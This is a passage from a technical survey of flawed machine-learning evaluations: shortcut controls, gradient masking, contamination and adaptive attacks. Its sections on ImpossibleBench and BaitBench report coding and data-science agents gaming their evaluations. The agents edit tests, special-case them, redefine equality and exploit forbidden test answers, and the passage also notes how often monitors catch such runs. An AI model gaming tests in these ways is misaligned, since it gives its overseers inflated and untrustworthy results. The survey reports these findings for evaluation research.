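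Such a result shows only that a cue is available, as *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) points out, and a score at chance does not show that the data are free of cues. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019), the researchers hid each answer in a pair of code words, one in each sentence. Neither word identified the answer alone, so a model given only one sentence could not beat chance, but a model given both could get every answer right without understanding either sentence. BERT's word-overlap shortcut also depends on both sentences, so hiding the premise would not have revealed it.

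Removing the image is the equivalent control for vision-language models. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) tested four commercial models on six benchmarks with the images or videos removed, without telling the models. They kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average. Guessing accounts for part of this. On MicroVQA, a set of five-option questions about microscope images, GPT-5.1 scored 44% without the images and 62% with them, while guessing would give 20%.

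Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions and answers from ReXVQA, a chest X-ray benchmark. On held-out questions, it outscored every leading vision-language model in the comparison and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. A top score on this benchmark is therefore not evidence that a model can read X-rays.

The result depends on the prompt's wording. In a further comparison, GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when the prompt said that the image was missing and asked for a best guess. Evaluators who use such a prompt may underestimate how well a model can answer from the text alone.

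A model may also fail to use a cue that it could learn with training. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a text-only model on four-fifths of a benchmark's questions and tested it on the rest, rotating the split until they had tested every question. Before this training, the model scored 25.5% on the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench (questions about space in videos) and 24.2% on MMStar, whose designers had selected questions that require an image. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar, a difference that the scores before training did not reveal. On MMMU, a set of exam questions, training added nothing, although GPT-4o answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without images, which Brown and colleagues attribute mostly to existing knowledge.

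Asadi and colleagues propose removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MicroVQA, this removed 77% of the questions. But if three models guessed independently among five options, at least one would be right on about 49% of the questions (1 − 0.8³), so luck alone could explain much of the removal. Because the remaining questions are ones that all three models got wrong without the image, GPT-5.1's score on them (15.4%, below the 20% expected from guessing) is a poor estimate of how well it interprets images. Asadi and colleagues acknowledge that the cleaned benchmark supports only comparisons among the models used to clean it.

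Hiding an entire X-ray cannot reveal a shortcut within it, because the hospital's mark is hidden along with the lungs. To expose that shortcut, an evaluator would have to hide the lungs and leave the mark visible.

### Tests that no correct program can pass

An agent that can read and edit the tests for its own code may pass them without solving the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens by altering tests from two programming benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified and LiveCodeBench, so that they contradict the task descriptions. In the *one-off* version, one test requires a wrong value, such as 3 where the description implies 2. In the *conflicting* version, two tests require different results for the same input.

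A language model altered the tests so that a program that follows the description cannot pass them. The correct score is therefore zero, and any pass shows that the agent exploited the tests. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded any altered test that passed with the original human repair or with no repair. They told the agents to follow the description, and to stop and report any faulty tests.

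GPT-5 nevertheless passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Agents edited the tests, wrote code that recognized a particular test, or redefined equality so that a comparison always succeeded.

The rates depended heavily on the setup. On conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, stricter instructions reduced GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting GPT-5 stop and ask for human help reduced its rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests nearly eliminated successful exploits, but agents then solved fewer of the original tasks.

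Subtracting these rates from an ordinary SWE-bench score would be wrong, because an agent can solve an ordinary task honestly. The researchers' "cheating" label is also debatable in some cases. One agent followed an altered test and justified this as backward compatibility, and Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether it had misunderstood the task.

The runs that passed also provide a positive control for *monitors*, models that look for misconduct in an agent's work. Since each of these runs contains an exploit, a perfect monitor would flag them all. Two Claude models flagged 86% to 89% of the LiveCodeBench runs but 42% to 65% of the SWE-bench runs.

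### Shortcuts planted in machine-learning tasks

*BaitBench* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted shortcuts in data instead of in the tests. Seven agents built models for artificial tables and tried to improve their scores on a public test set. The agents could see the test set's answers, but their instructions forbade using them except through the scoring program. The researchers then scored the models on a hidden test set where the shortcuts no longer worked.

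| Task | Shortcut in the public test | Hidden test | Runs judged to exploit it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity overlap | Rows from the same source, such as a user, are also in the training data | New sources | 82.5% |
| Near-duplicates | Near-copies with the same answers are in the training data | No copies | 72.5% |
| No signal | Answers are coin flips, so only fitting the public answers helps | New coin flips | 16.3% |

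Language models that could see the hidden scores judged whether each final solution exploited a shortcut, and they classified 57.1% of runs as exploitation. Adding a warning against leakage and duplicates lowered the average exploitation rate from 60.2% to 54.0%. Much of the change came from GPT-5.4, whose rate fell by 24 points, while four of the models showed no significant change. Most agents usually showed in their work that they had recognized the shortcut.

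Prasad and colleagues call this behavior reward hacking, but the basic instructions did not say that the model would later face new sources. If it were going to see the same users again, using what it had learned about each one would be legitimate. The results are therefore better evidence that agents report inflated scores than that they intend to deceive. An innocent explanation is less plausible for agents that were given the warning, though, and their rate was still above 50%.

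An agent can also show a false gain on the coin-flip task without copying answers. The smallest tables had 20 public test rows, so an agent that keeps the best of ten independent sets of random guesses would score about 67% on them.

### What each artifact requires

In each of these controls, the evaluator constructs a case whose correct outcome is certain, runs the evaluation on it without other changes, and distrusts the original score if the outcome is wrong. Each artifact needs a different case.

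| Control | Correct outcome | What a wrong outcome reveals | What the control can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plant an adversarial example | The attack finds it | The attack is too weak for this model | Natural adversarial examples that are harder to find |
| Shuffle the labels and repeat the analysis | Chance | The analysis passes on label information | Existing duplicates, illegitimate inputs, shortcuts |
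| Hide an essential input | Chance | The rest of the input gives answers away, or the model has memorized them | Cues in the hidden part or in a combination of parts |
| Make the tests impossible | No passes | The agent exploits the tests | Shortcuts that do not involve the tests |
| Plant a shortcut and remove it from a hidden test | Similar scores on both tests | The solution relies on the shortcut | Shortcuts that nobody planted |

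An attack also benefits from a negative control, such as a picture that a verifier has certified as robust. An attack that appears to succeed on that picture must be faulty. This check could have exposed the oversized changes in the first version of Zhang and colleagues' report. A check for leakage needs a positive control, such as the leaks Korkmaz planted in simulated data.

Shortcuts are the hardest of the three problems to build a control for. An evaluator can shuffle labels without knowing where a leak is, and can run the binarization test without knowing why an attack fails. But to expose a shortcut, the evaluator has to remove the information the skill needs and leave the cue in place, which requires at least a rough idea of what the cue might be.

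## Warning signs in results already reported

A control involves building a special case and running the whole evaluation on it. Some faults take less work to find, using the numbers a paper already reports or a few extra runs, because they produce results that cannot all be correct.

### Five warning signs of a failed attack

Robust accuracy depends on the worst change in a set of allowed changes. If a set B contains everything in a set A, its worst change is at least as bad:

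max over δ in A of loss(f(x + δ), y) ≤ max over δ in B of loss(f(x + δ), y)

True robust accuracy therefore cannot rise when the attacker gets more options. Measured robust accuracy can, because an attack may miss the maximum. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* lists five signs of masking, and each one follows from an ordering of this kind:

1. A larger budget does not make the attack more successful. Every change within 4/255 is also within 8/255, so whatever worked at the smaller budget still works at the larger one.
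2. An attack without any limit sometimes fails. An attacker who may set every pixel to any value can replace the cat with a picture that the model calls a dog.
3. A one-step attack beats an iterative one. The iterative attack could have taken the same step and stopped.
4. A black-box attack beats a white-box one. An attacker with full access can ignore the gradients and do what the black-box attacker did.
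5. Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds adversarial examples that a gradient attack missed. Both search the same region, and the gradient attack has better information.

The second sign appears well before the attacker's budget is unlimited. If each pixel can change by half its range, the attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform gray. The model gives that gray picture only one label, so with ten equally common classes its robust accuracy is at most 10%. Only a model that never gives the competing answer, such as one that labels every picture a cat, can resist an unlimited attack.

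Suppose a paper reports 60% robust accuracy at 4/255 and 65% at 8/255, on the same pictures. Every attack that succeeds at 4/255 is also allowed at 8/255, so the true value at 8/255 is at most 60% and the 65% must be wrong. The cause could be masking, too few attack steps or a programming error. Equal figures at both budgets would not prove either one right or wrong. One of the ballot classifiers scored the same at every budget because its gradient was zero, yet it also held up well against a working attack at the smaller budgets.

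The ordering also applies to a budget of zero, since an attacker is always allowed to leave the picture unchanged. Kurakin and colleagues' network broke this rule by being more accurate on attacked pictures than on clean ones, and the cause was a data leak.

Two attacks can give the same robust accuracy even though they break different pictures. Suppose each attack breaks 40 of 100 pictures, which gives a robust accuracy of 60%. If only 25 of those pictures are broken by both, the attacks together break 55, and robust accuracy is at most 45%. Evaluators should therefore compare attacks picture by picture and count a picture as robust only if no attack breaks it.

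### Masking that shows none of the five signs

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues wrote in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) that researchers had nevertheless come to treat the absence of all five signs as proof that a defense does not rely on masking.

Their counterexample is parametric noise injection, a defense that adds random noise inside the network each time it runs and learns during training how much to add. They adversarially trained networks on ImageNet with and without the noise, then attacked the noisy networks with ordinary PGD and with PGD that averages its gradients over several draws of the noise. The table gives accuracy at a budget of 4/255 for one version of the defense.

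| Network | Without noise, PGD | With noise, PGD | With noise, averaged PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 50.9% | 60.6% | 44.5% |
| DeiT-S, 1,000 classes | 27.2% | 31.1% | 25.9% |

The noise appeared to raise the first network's score by 10 points but actually lowered it by at least 6. All five versions of the defense tested on ResNet-50 ended up 3 to 8 points below the network without noise.

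The checklist probably fails to detect the noise because the noise makes individual gradients inaccurate but leaves them correct on average. That would weaken both one-step and iterative attacks at every budget, so the figures are all too high but in the correct order.

Popovic and colleagues did not run the five tests on their own networks. They relied on the defense's original paper for the claim that it passes, so the ImageNet networks might have shown one of the signs. Their conclusion holds anyway, because two numbers can be in the right order even when both are wrong. They recommend adding an averaged attack to the checklist. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) criticizes such tests for a different reason, which is that they mostly give a yes or no instead of measuring how much masking there is.

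An evaluator can also remove a warning sign by accident. *When Normalization Selects the Sign* (Friedewald, Alla and colleagues, 2026) studies a small simulated quantum classifier that detects tampering with power-grid measurements, and reports that all 50 of its masking checks passed. Each check used a single example, and ten reused earlier results. One condition for passing was that the loss must not fall as the attack budget grows. But the team carried the best attack from each smaller budget forward to the larger ones, so the loss could not fall and the condition could only have caught a bug. When the PGD runs were examined separately, 5 of 40 violated this condition.

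Carrying attacks forward is the right way to calculate the final figure, but a check for masking should use the separate runs. Friedewald and colleagues kept and reported those runs, and they do not treat passing the checks as evidence of worst-case robustness.

### Comparing gradients with finite differences

A gradient predicts how the loss will respond to a small change in the picture, so an evaluator can make the change and see. For a direction v of length 1 and a small step η, the prediction should be close to the measured slope:

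v · ∇ loss(x) ≈ [loss(x + ηv) − loss(x − ηv)] / (2η)

The right-hand side is a *finite difference*, which takes only two runs of the model to calculate. If the two sides differ greatly, either the program computes the wrong gradient or the loss has jumps that the gradient does not reflect.

The result depends on the step size η. In the two-pixel cat model with rounding, the gradient is zero at the picture (0.56, 0.53). If the evaluator darkens and brightens the first pixel by 0.001, its rounded value stays the same, so the finite difference is also zero and the check passes. With a step of 0.02, the darkened pixel rounds to 0.5 and the brightened one to 0.6. The measured slope is then about 9.5, which exposes the masking. The saturated version of the model passes with either step, because the computer stores the loss as exactly zero on both sides. Agreement means that the gradient is calculated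 correctly, but it can still be useless to an attacker.

Guesmi and Shafique (2025) used this check in *DRIFT* to argue that their defense does not mask gradients. The defense places one of four small filters, chosen at random, in front of a classifier, and trains the filters so that their gradients point in different directions. For an ImageNet classifier, the typical mismatch between predicted and measured slopes in random directions was 0.005 to 0.008, which they took as a sign that the gradients were informative.

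A mismatch of 0.005 is small only if the slopes are much larger. The median length of the gradient was 1.67. When a picture consists of many numbers, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, and the typical slope along it is the gradient's length divided by the square root of the number of values in the picture. For a color picture of the usual 224 by 224 pixels, that is 1.67/√150,528, or about 0.004. The mismatch was as large as the slope being checked, so a gradient pointing in a completely different direction could have produced much the same result.

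They also plotted the loss around a picture and found a smooth surface, but almost any loss looks smooth over a region as small as the one they plotted. The plot extends only 3/255 along each of two directions of length 1, whereas changing every pixel by the full budget of 4/255 covers a distance of about 6, roughly 500 times as far.

A more informative experiment in the same paper averaged the attack's gradients over several random draws per step. Accuracy at 4/255 fell from 57.6% with 5 draws to 44.4% with 10 and 38.6% with 20. The headline figure for this classifier, 56.7%, is close to the result with 5 draws. This is stochastic gradient masking, because an attacker can overcome the randomness by averaging over more draws. Accuracy was still falling at 20 draws, so even 38.6% probably overstates the classifier's robustness.

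### Indicators of attack failure

The five signs come from comparing final results. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) instead defines six indicators based on what happens while the attack runs, and gives a fix for each.

| Indicator | When it triggers | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or its calculation fails | Use a differentiable stand-in (BPDA) |
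| Unstable predictions | The loss varies by 10% or more among 100 random points very close to the picture | Average the loss over random changes |
| Silent success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later, harmless point | Return the best point found |
| Incomplete optimization | The last 10 steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use more steps or larger ones |
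| Transfer failure | The change fools the stand-in model but not the real one | Include the whole defense in the attack |
| Unconstrained attack failure | An attack without a limit fails | Use a different loss |

Silent success was a newly discovered problem. The standard PGD implementations in the four most popular Python libraries for such attacks all returned the last point on the path, even if an earlier one had fooled the model.

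The team applied the indicators to seven defenses, most of which other researchers had already broken. Every original evaluation triggered at least one indicator. After the matching repairs, measured accuracy fell from 32–95% to 0–9%. One defense had looked 48% accurate because its designers ran PGD for 10 steps, and running 100 steps reduced its accuracy to zero. No indicator triggered for an undefended network or for an adversarially trained one, which kept 48% accuracy.

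Pintor and colleagues also tried two automated gradient attacks from AutoAttack, which differ only in their loss function. With defensive distillation, accuracy was 99% under the first attack and 0% under the second. With a defense that rejects suspicious pictures, it was 3% under the first and 68% under the second. Neither loss was safe to use alone, but the unconstrained-attack indicator triggered in both cases where an attack failed.

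The team designed the indicators around known failures, so these results provide little evidence about unknown ones. The team compares its method to software testing, which can find bugs but cannot prove that none are left.

*Auto-ART* includes an automatic screen for gradient masking that combines three signals: the average length of the gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and how much the gradient changes when noise is added. The screen flags a model if at least two signals exceed their thresholds. It caught 11 of 12 setups known to mask gradients (92%). But the threshold for gradient length was chosen to reach that rate on the same 12 setups, so the 92% is itself a score on data used to tune the screen. Even in a fresh test, 11 out of 12 would be consistent with a true rate as low as about 62%. The paper's abstract describes the 92% as the share of flagged setups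 that mask gradients, but it is the share of masking setups that the screen flagged.

The gradient-length signal also oddly treats an average length above 0.1 as suspicious. A saturated ballot classifier has a gradient length of zero and would pass. The classifier in *DRIFT* has a median length of 1.67 and would fail, although Guesmi and Shafique offer that number as evidence of healthy gradients. The two papers use different datasets, so the threshold may not carry over, but they cannot both be right that gradient length alone reveals masking.

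### Score patterns that suggest leakage or shortcuts

Leaks and shortcuts produce fewer outright contradictions in reported results than gradient masking does, because an average over test items has no nested attack budgets to compare. Wrong labels provide one of the few hard limits. If a share w of the test labels is wrong, a model that always gives the true answer scores 1 − w. With 5% wrong labels, a model can score 97% only if it reproduces at least two-fifths of the wrong labels.

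A leak is the obvious explanation, but if the same people labeled the training set and regularly confused two breeds of dog, the model may have learned their confusion from the training labels alone. This is much less plausible when the labeling errors are random. GPT-5.2's success on nearly impossible problems in SWE-bench Verified was a similar warning sign.

A combined AUC that is higher than the AUC within every group can be a sign of shortcut learning. The pneumonia network of Zech and colleagues had this pattern. It proves that differences between the groups raised the score, but the model may not have used a shortcut, because patients at one hospital could also have been sicker and easier to diagnose.

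The best-known warning sign of contamination is a drop in scores on items newer than the model's training data. *Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (2025) recounts an extreme case in which GPT-4 regularly solved easy problems published on the programming site Codeforces before September 5, 2021, but none of those published later.

Most drops are much smaller. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) compares three models on competition problems from before and after their training ended. All three did better on the older problems, Gemini-2.5-Pro by 14.4%. But the pattern was mixed or reversed for some competitions, possibly because their difficulty varies from year to year. In a small experiment in *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), contamination mattered less than difficulty.

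The drop can also depend on how the questions are written. Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2025), in *Test of Time*, had a language model write 1,643 questions based on theorems in mathematics and physics papers from a 26-month period. Eight models scored an average of 2.2 points higher on questions from papers published after their training ended. The team then blanked out terms in the abstracts of papers from the same collection and asked three models to fill them in. All three did worse on the newer papers.

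That second drop was only 0.7 to 2.3 points on about 2,000 blanks, which could be chance. On abstracts from an earlier benchmark, three other models dropped by 3.5 to 5.3 points, which is stronger evidence. Zhang and colleagues also report that the well-known drop on LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark, disappeared when a language model rewrote the problems. A flat curve is therefore weak evidence that a model has not trained on the source material. The questions may simply no longer resemble the text the model trained on.

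Two other patterns are even weaker warning signs. First, scores often rise with an item's similarity to the training data. This would happen if the model had memorized near-copies, but it would also happen without a leak, because typical items have more close neighbors and are usually easier. Second, complex models may far outperform simple ones, as they did in the civil war papers until the leaks were corrected. Real progress in image recognition has produced the same gap. It is most suspicious for small tables of noisy data, where a complex model has little extra structure to find.

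| Pattern | What it proves | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy rises with the attack budget | The figure at the larger budget is too high | Different test pictures at each budget |
| An unlimited attack fails | The attack missed an adversarial example | A model that never gives another answer |
| A weaker attack breaks pictures that a stronger one missed | The stronger attack's figure is too high | Nothing, if both kept to the same budget |
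| Accuracy is the same at several budgets | Nothing | A robust model |
| The score exceeds the share of correct labels | The model reproduces wrong labels | The same mistakes in the training labels |
| Combined AUC exceeds the AUC in every group | Differences between groups raise the score | Real differences in how hard the cases are |
| Scores drop on newer items | Nothing | Harder items |
| Scores rise with similarity to training items | Nothing | Typical items are easier |
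| Complex models far outperform simple ones | Nothing | Complex models are better at the task |

### When a result seems too good to be true

Readers also distrust results simply because they are much better than earlier ones. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) gives an argument for this suspicion, which two hypothetical claims about CIFAR-10 can illustrate. The first claim is that a defense classifies 90% of pictures correctly however an attacker alters them within a distance of 4/255. The second is that a defense that can also reject pictures as suspicious succeeds on 90% of them at 8/255. This second defense succeeds on a picture if it labels the original correctly and either rejects or correctly labels every altered version within that distance.

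Most experts would doubt the first claim, because the best classifier known at the time reached about 79%. Tramèr proved that the second claim implies the first, even though detecting that a picture has been tampered with seems easier than recognizing what it shows.

The proof turns a detector that is robust at budget ε into a classifier that is robust at ε/2. The classifier runs the detector on the picture and uses the detector's label if it gives one. If the detector rejects the picture, the classifier searches all pictures within ε/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses the label the detector gives that one.

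This works because the attacker has moved the original picture by at most ε/2. The search must find a picture the detector accepts, since the detector accepts the original and the original is within ε/2 of the attacked picture. Any picture it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε away from the original. Within that distance the detector never accepts a picture and labels it wrongly, so the label is correct.

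Tramèr applied this to 14 published detectors, and the results claimed for 12 of them implied a classifier far more robust than any known. One detector was reported to have at least 80% robust accuracy against perturbations of size 26/255, which implies a classifier with 80% at 13/255, where the best known classifier had 44%. None of the papers mentioned such a breakthrough. Most had tested their detector only against fixed attacks, and other researchers later broke many of the detectors.

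One claim of robustness on handwritten digits was worse than implausible, because the perturbation budget was larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class. An attacker with that budget can usually replace the image with one of a different digit, such as a 3 with an 8.

For the rest, the argument has a gap, which Tramèr acknowledges. The theorem implies only a classifier whose search would take far too long to run, and perhaps slow classifiers can be much more robust than fast ones. Tramèr doubts it, because a lack of data seems to limit robustness more than a lack of computing power. Adversarial training reaches 100% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10's training pictures, but this does not carry over to new ones. Certified defenses also fit the theorem well. The best certified classifier in the comparison had 39% robust accuracy at 4/255, and a certified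 detector had 37% at 8/255.

The same reasoning would mislead in several situations. A certified result is correct however surprising it is, and Tramèr considers it quite plausible that slow computation could improve certificates. The theorem applies only to true measures of distance, so it does not cover attacks that paste a patch onto the picture. The classifiers Tramèr used for comparison on CIFAR-10 had no extra training data. If the amount of data limits robustness, a team with much more data could achieve a large and real improvement.

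How much doubt is reasonable depends on the quality of the evaluation as well as the size of the claim. Suppose that 5% of claims this large are true and that true ones always do well when tested. If half of the false claims also do well, because the attacks are weak, the chance that a successful claim is true is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5) ≈ 10%

If only 1% of false claims would survive the attack, because it was adaptive and had passed something like the binarization test, the chance that the claim is true is about 84%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how the same initial suspicion can lead to opposite verdicts depending on the strength of the attack, so a reader who rejects the claim in both cases is ignoring the evidence.

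Dismissing every large improvement would have meant rejecting adversarial training, the one empirical defense that, in Tramèr's judgment, has held up. It must have looked suspicious in 2017. Mądry and colleagues claimed substantial robustness against an attacker with full access to the model, after the previous leading defense, defensive distillation, had proved no better than having no defense.

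## Remedies that work for one artifact and not for another

The invented animal classifier has a leak, a shortcut and weaknesses that a poor attack missed, so we can use it to see which problems each remedy fixes. Its team reported 82% accuracy and 60% robust accuracy. The table gives the scores the team would report after applying each remedy on its own.

| Remedy | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Faults still hidden |
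|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 60% | All three |
| New images from the same source | 80% | 60% | Shortcut, gradient masking |
| Random backgrounds | 40% | At most 40% | Gradient masking |
| A suitable attack | 82% | 2% | Leak, shortcut |
| Repeated runs | 82%, with smaller error bars | 60%, with smaller error bars | All three |

The row for random backgrounds assumes that the team also leaves out the 100 images copied from the training set, since the classifier might recognize those animals against any background. Robust accuracy in that row cannot exceed the clean accuracy of 40%, but the estimate from the weak attack would probably still be too high.

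New images give a better forecast. But with 1,000 images in each test, a drop from 82% to 80% could be due to chance, so it does not prove there was a leak.

Repeated runs can make matters worse. Suppose the team trains the classifier 25 times and its accuracy has a standard deviation of one point across runs. The average then has a standard error of 0.2 points, and a reader who sees "82.0% ± 0.2" will think it rules out 80%. Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *REFORMS*, a reporting checklist for science that uses machine learning, that enlarging an unrepresentative sample can shrink the confidence interval without reducing the bias.

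### Rebuilding two famous test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) tried the first remedy on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Researchers had tuned their models against the same test images for almost ten years, so the models might have adapted to those images. The team collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet, using the original sources and labeling instructions. Every model did worse on the new images than on the original test images.

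| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| Best on CIFAR-10 | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| Random features (an older method) on CIFAR-10 | 85.6% | 73.1% |
| Best on ImageNet | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| AlexNet on ImageNet | 56.5% | 44.0% |

The researchers divide such a drop into three parts:

drop = effect of reusing the old test + difference between the two kinds of image + sampling error

Sampling error is too small to explain the results, since a score on 10,000 images is within about one point of the true value. Newer models gained more on the new images than on the old ones, with each additional point on the original test matched by about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 test and 1.1 on the new ImageNet test. The models' ranking hardly changed. If reuse of the original test were the cause, newer models should have gained less on the new images, because they came out of more rounds of tuning.

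Recht and colleagues therefore consider reuse an unlikely explanation and think that the new images were slightly harder. They can't exclude every effect of reuse, since it might have lowered every model's score by the same number of points. Some later papers wrongly cite the drop as a measurement of overfitting. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports the conclusion correctly, and adds that a follow-up study of Kaggle, a platform for machine-learning contests, also found that rankings held up on private test data.

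The researchers also showed that the scores depend heavily on which images are chosen. They asked at least ten online workers whether each candidate image showed the intended object, and called the share who said yes the image's *selection frequency*. They then built three versions of the new ImageNet test, all correctly labeled. On the version that matched the original test's selection frequencies, average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test. It was 3.2 points lower on the version limited to images with a frequency of at least 0.7, and 2.1 points higher on the version made up of the most frequently selected images.

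The matching was biased. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, point out that ten workers give only a noisy estimate of an image's selection frequency. The new images came from an unfiltered pool in which most images were worse than those in ImageNet, so a high estimate for one of them was more often due to chance. With 40 workers per image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. Correcting for this bias left only 3.6 ± 1.5 points of the 11.7-point drop unexplained.

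A fresh test set can make a sound benchmark look contaminated if the new images are harder. The new score is a fair estimate of performance on images like the new ones, but the difference between the two scores measures leakage only if both tests are equally hard.

Adversarial training did not protect against the drop either. On CIFAR-10, a model trained this way lost about as much as the trend for the other models predicted.

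### New questions for language models

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) followed the example of the ImageNet study in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, although they describe that study as having "measured overfitting in ImageNet". They built GSM1k, 1,205 new problems meant to match GSM8k, the standard test of school arithmetic. People wrote the problems without help from language models, so that no model's training data could influence the problems.

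The team did much more than the ImageNet researchers could to check that the two tests were equally hard. Given four old problems and one new one, people picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. In 15 minutes, they solved an average of 4.1 old problems or 4.4 new ones. Two language models that predate GSM8k, and so could not have trained on it, also did about equally well on both sets. This is a sensible negative control, though such early models probably solved few problems in either set.

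Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems than on GSM8k, and almost every version of Phi and Mistral scored lower. Models that were more likely to generate GSM8k's text tended to have larger drops, which suggests that some had partly memorized it. But the leading models of the time showed almost no drop, and even Phi-2, which dropped by 6%, solved more than half of the new problems.

A small gap does not prove that a model never saw the old test. Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family without a gap, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that the company cleaned the training data for that model alone. They think it more likely that a sufficiently capable model can solve new problems whether or not it trained on the old ones. In that case there is a leak, but it adds little to the score.

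More recent models have shown larger gaps on altered tasks. MaxxBench takes 89 programming tasks from the DeepSWE benchmark and slightly changes their requirements or starting code. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports a rerun in which DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi-K3.1-Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. This is weaker evidence than GSM1k's, because the rerun includes no check that the altered tasks are as easy as the originals for a programmer who has seen neither.

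Other benchmarks replace their questions regularly. *MMBench-Live* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automates this for MMBench, a test for models that take images and text. Its software finds recent images, writes questions about them and checks the answers. It produced about 5,900 questions in one or two hours for about $30, and roughly 96% of the answers in a manually checked sample were correct. A test based on the model's confidence still found signs of memorization on the new questions, but they were weaker than on the original ones.

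To keep old and new scores comparable, the software looks for images with the same recurring visual patterns as the old ones. For example, many of MMBench's questions about spatial relations use maps, so the new ones do too. This helps preserve the models' ranking, but it may also preserve shortcuts. If a model can answer the old map questions by using some quirk of how maps look, the new maps probably have the same quirk. Liu and colleagues did not test for this, but they acknowledge that updates cannot fully eliminate memorization of common objects, scenes and styles.

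New material can also be harder for reasons unrelated to leakage. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a test built from medical cases, 32 of 38 models did worse on cases published after their training ended than on the whole set. The largest drop was about 4%. The researchers attribute the drops to both outdated medical knowledge and contamination, but the comparison can't separate the two. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) notes in its review of earlier work that a recent date doesn't guarantee a clean test, because new text can repeat old material.

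### Hidden tests and disclosed defenses

A hidden test set protects against leakage because the people who build the model can neither train on it nor use it to choose among models. Kaggle's contests have two test sets. Participants see their scores on one during the contest, and the other stays private. *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) describes the private set as a protection against overfitting to the first. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that in most scientific research the person who builds the model also has all the data, which is often why leaks occur.

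Keeping a test secret doesn't help if the model trained on the documents used to write the questions, and hiding the test from the model only while it is running is not enough. Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for agents, checks an agent's work with tests that the agent cannot see. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* describes an audit in which Kimi K3.1, in 23.3% of its attempts, stated rules that appeared only in those tests, while its predecessor never did. In the paper's own rerun, an automatic judge found that the new model stated such rules on 9 of 63 tasks and the old one on 1 of 63.

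Some of these rules could be good guesses. In one task, the model had to harmonize a melody for four voices, and it listed the exact vocal ranges that the hidden test checked, but textbooks give similar ranges. The auditors found better evidence when they edited a task file to contradict a hidden rule and the model kept following the old rule. A model that was only guessing from the task should have changed its guess.

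Testing a commercial model also means sending it the questions. Zhang and colleagues kept some finished problems out of GSM1k in case the others leaked this way.

A robustness test cannot rely on secrecy, because the attacker must know the defense. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* specifies that an adaptive attack is designed after the defense is complete. If the defender changes the defense, the evaluator must redesign the attack to account for the change. The paper compares a final adaptive attack to evaluating a model on test data. In both cases the builder must stop adjusting the model before the final test, but the attacker may study the model for as long as necessary.

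By 2020, most researchers accepted in principle that defenses should be tested with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined 13 defenses from leading conferences, and almost all of the original papers had included such tests. The team still substantially reduced the accuracy of all 13 using only known techniques. The designers of 12 defenses agreed that the attacks worked, and the designers of the other did not reply.

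One of these defenses, k-Winners-Take-All, keeps only the largest outputs of each network layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the picture can change which outputs are largest, so the loss jumps and its gradient is valid only very close to the picture. The designers intended this to stop gradient attacks. With adversarial training, they reported 50.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 random changes to the picture at each step of their attack, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

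In a second case, the original attack was adaptive but had the wrong goal. The defense rejects a picture if adding random noise changes the network's scores too much. Its designers averaged their attack over the noise, as the standard advice recommends, but the attack also made the network unusually confident in its wrong answer, which the detector could pick up. A new attack kept the averaging but made the network's scores resemble those of an ordinary picture of another class. It always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught none of the altered pictures, compared with the 71.4% reported in the original paper.

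A third defense used so much randomness that it misclassified even unaltered pictures 5% to 10% of the time. An attacker could submit the same picture until the answer was wrong. In this case, repeated runs did expose a weakness, because the randomness itself caused it.

No single attack would have worked against all 13 defenses, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that nobody can fully automate adaptive attacks. Many of the original papers reused an attack adapted to an earlier defense. A paper's claim to include an adaptive attack is therefore weak evidence unless the paper explains how the attack targets its own defense.

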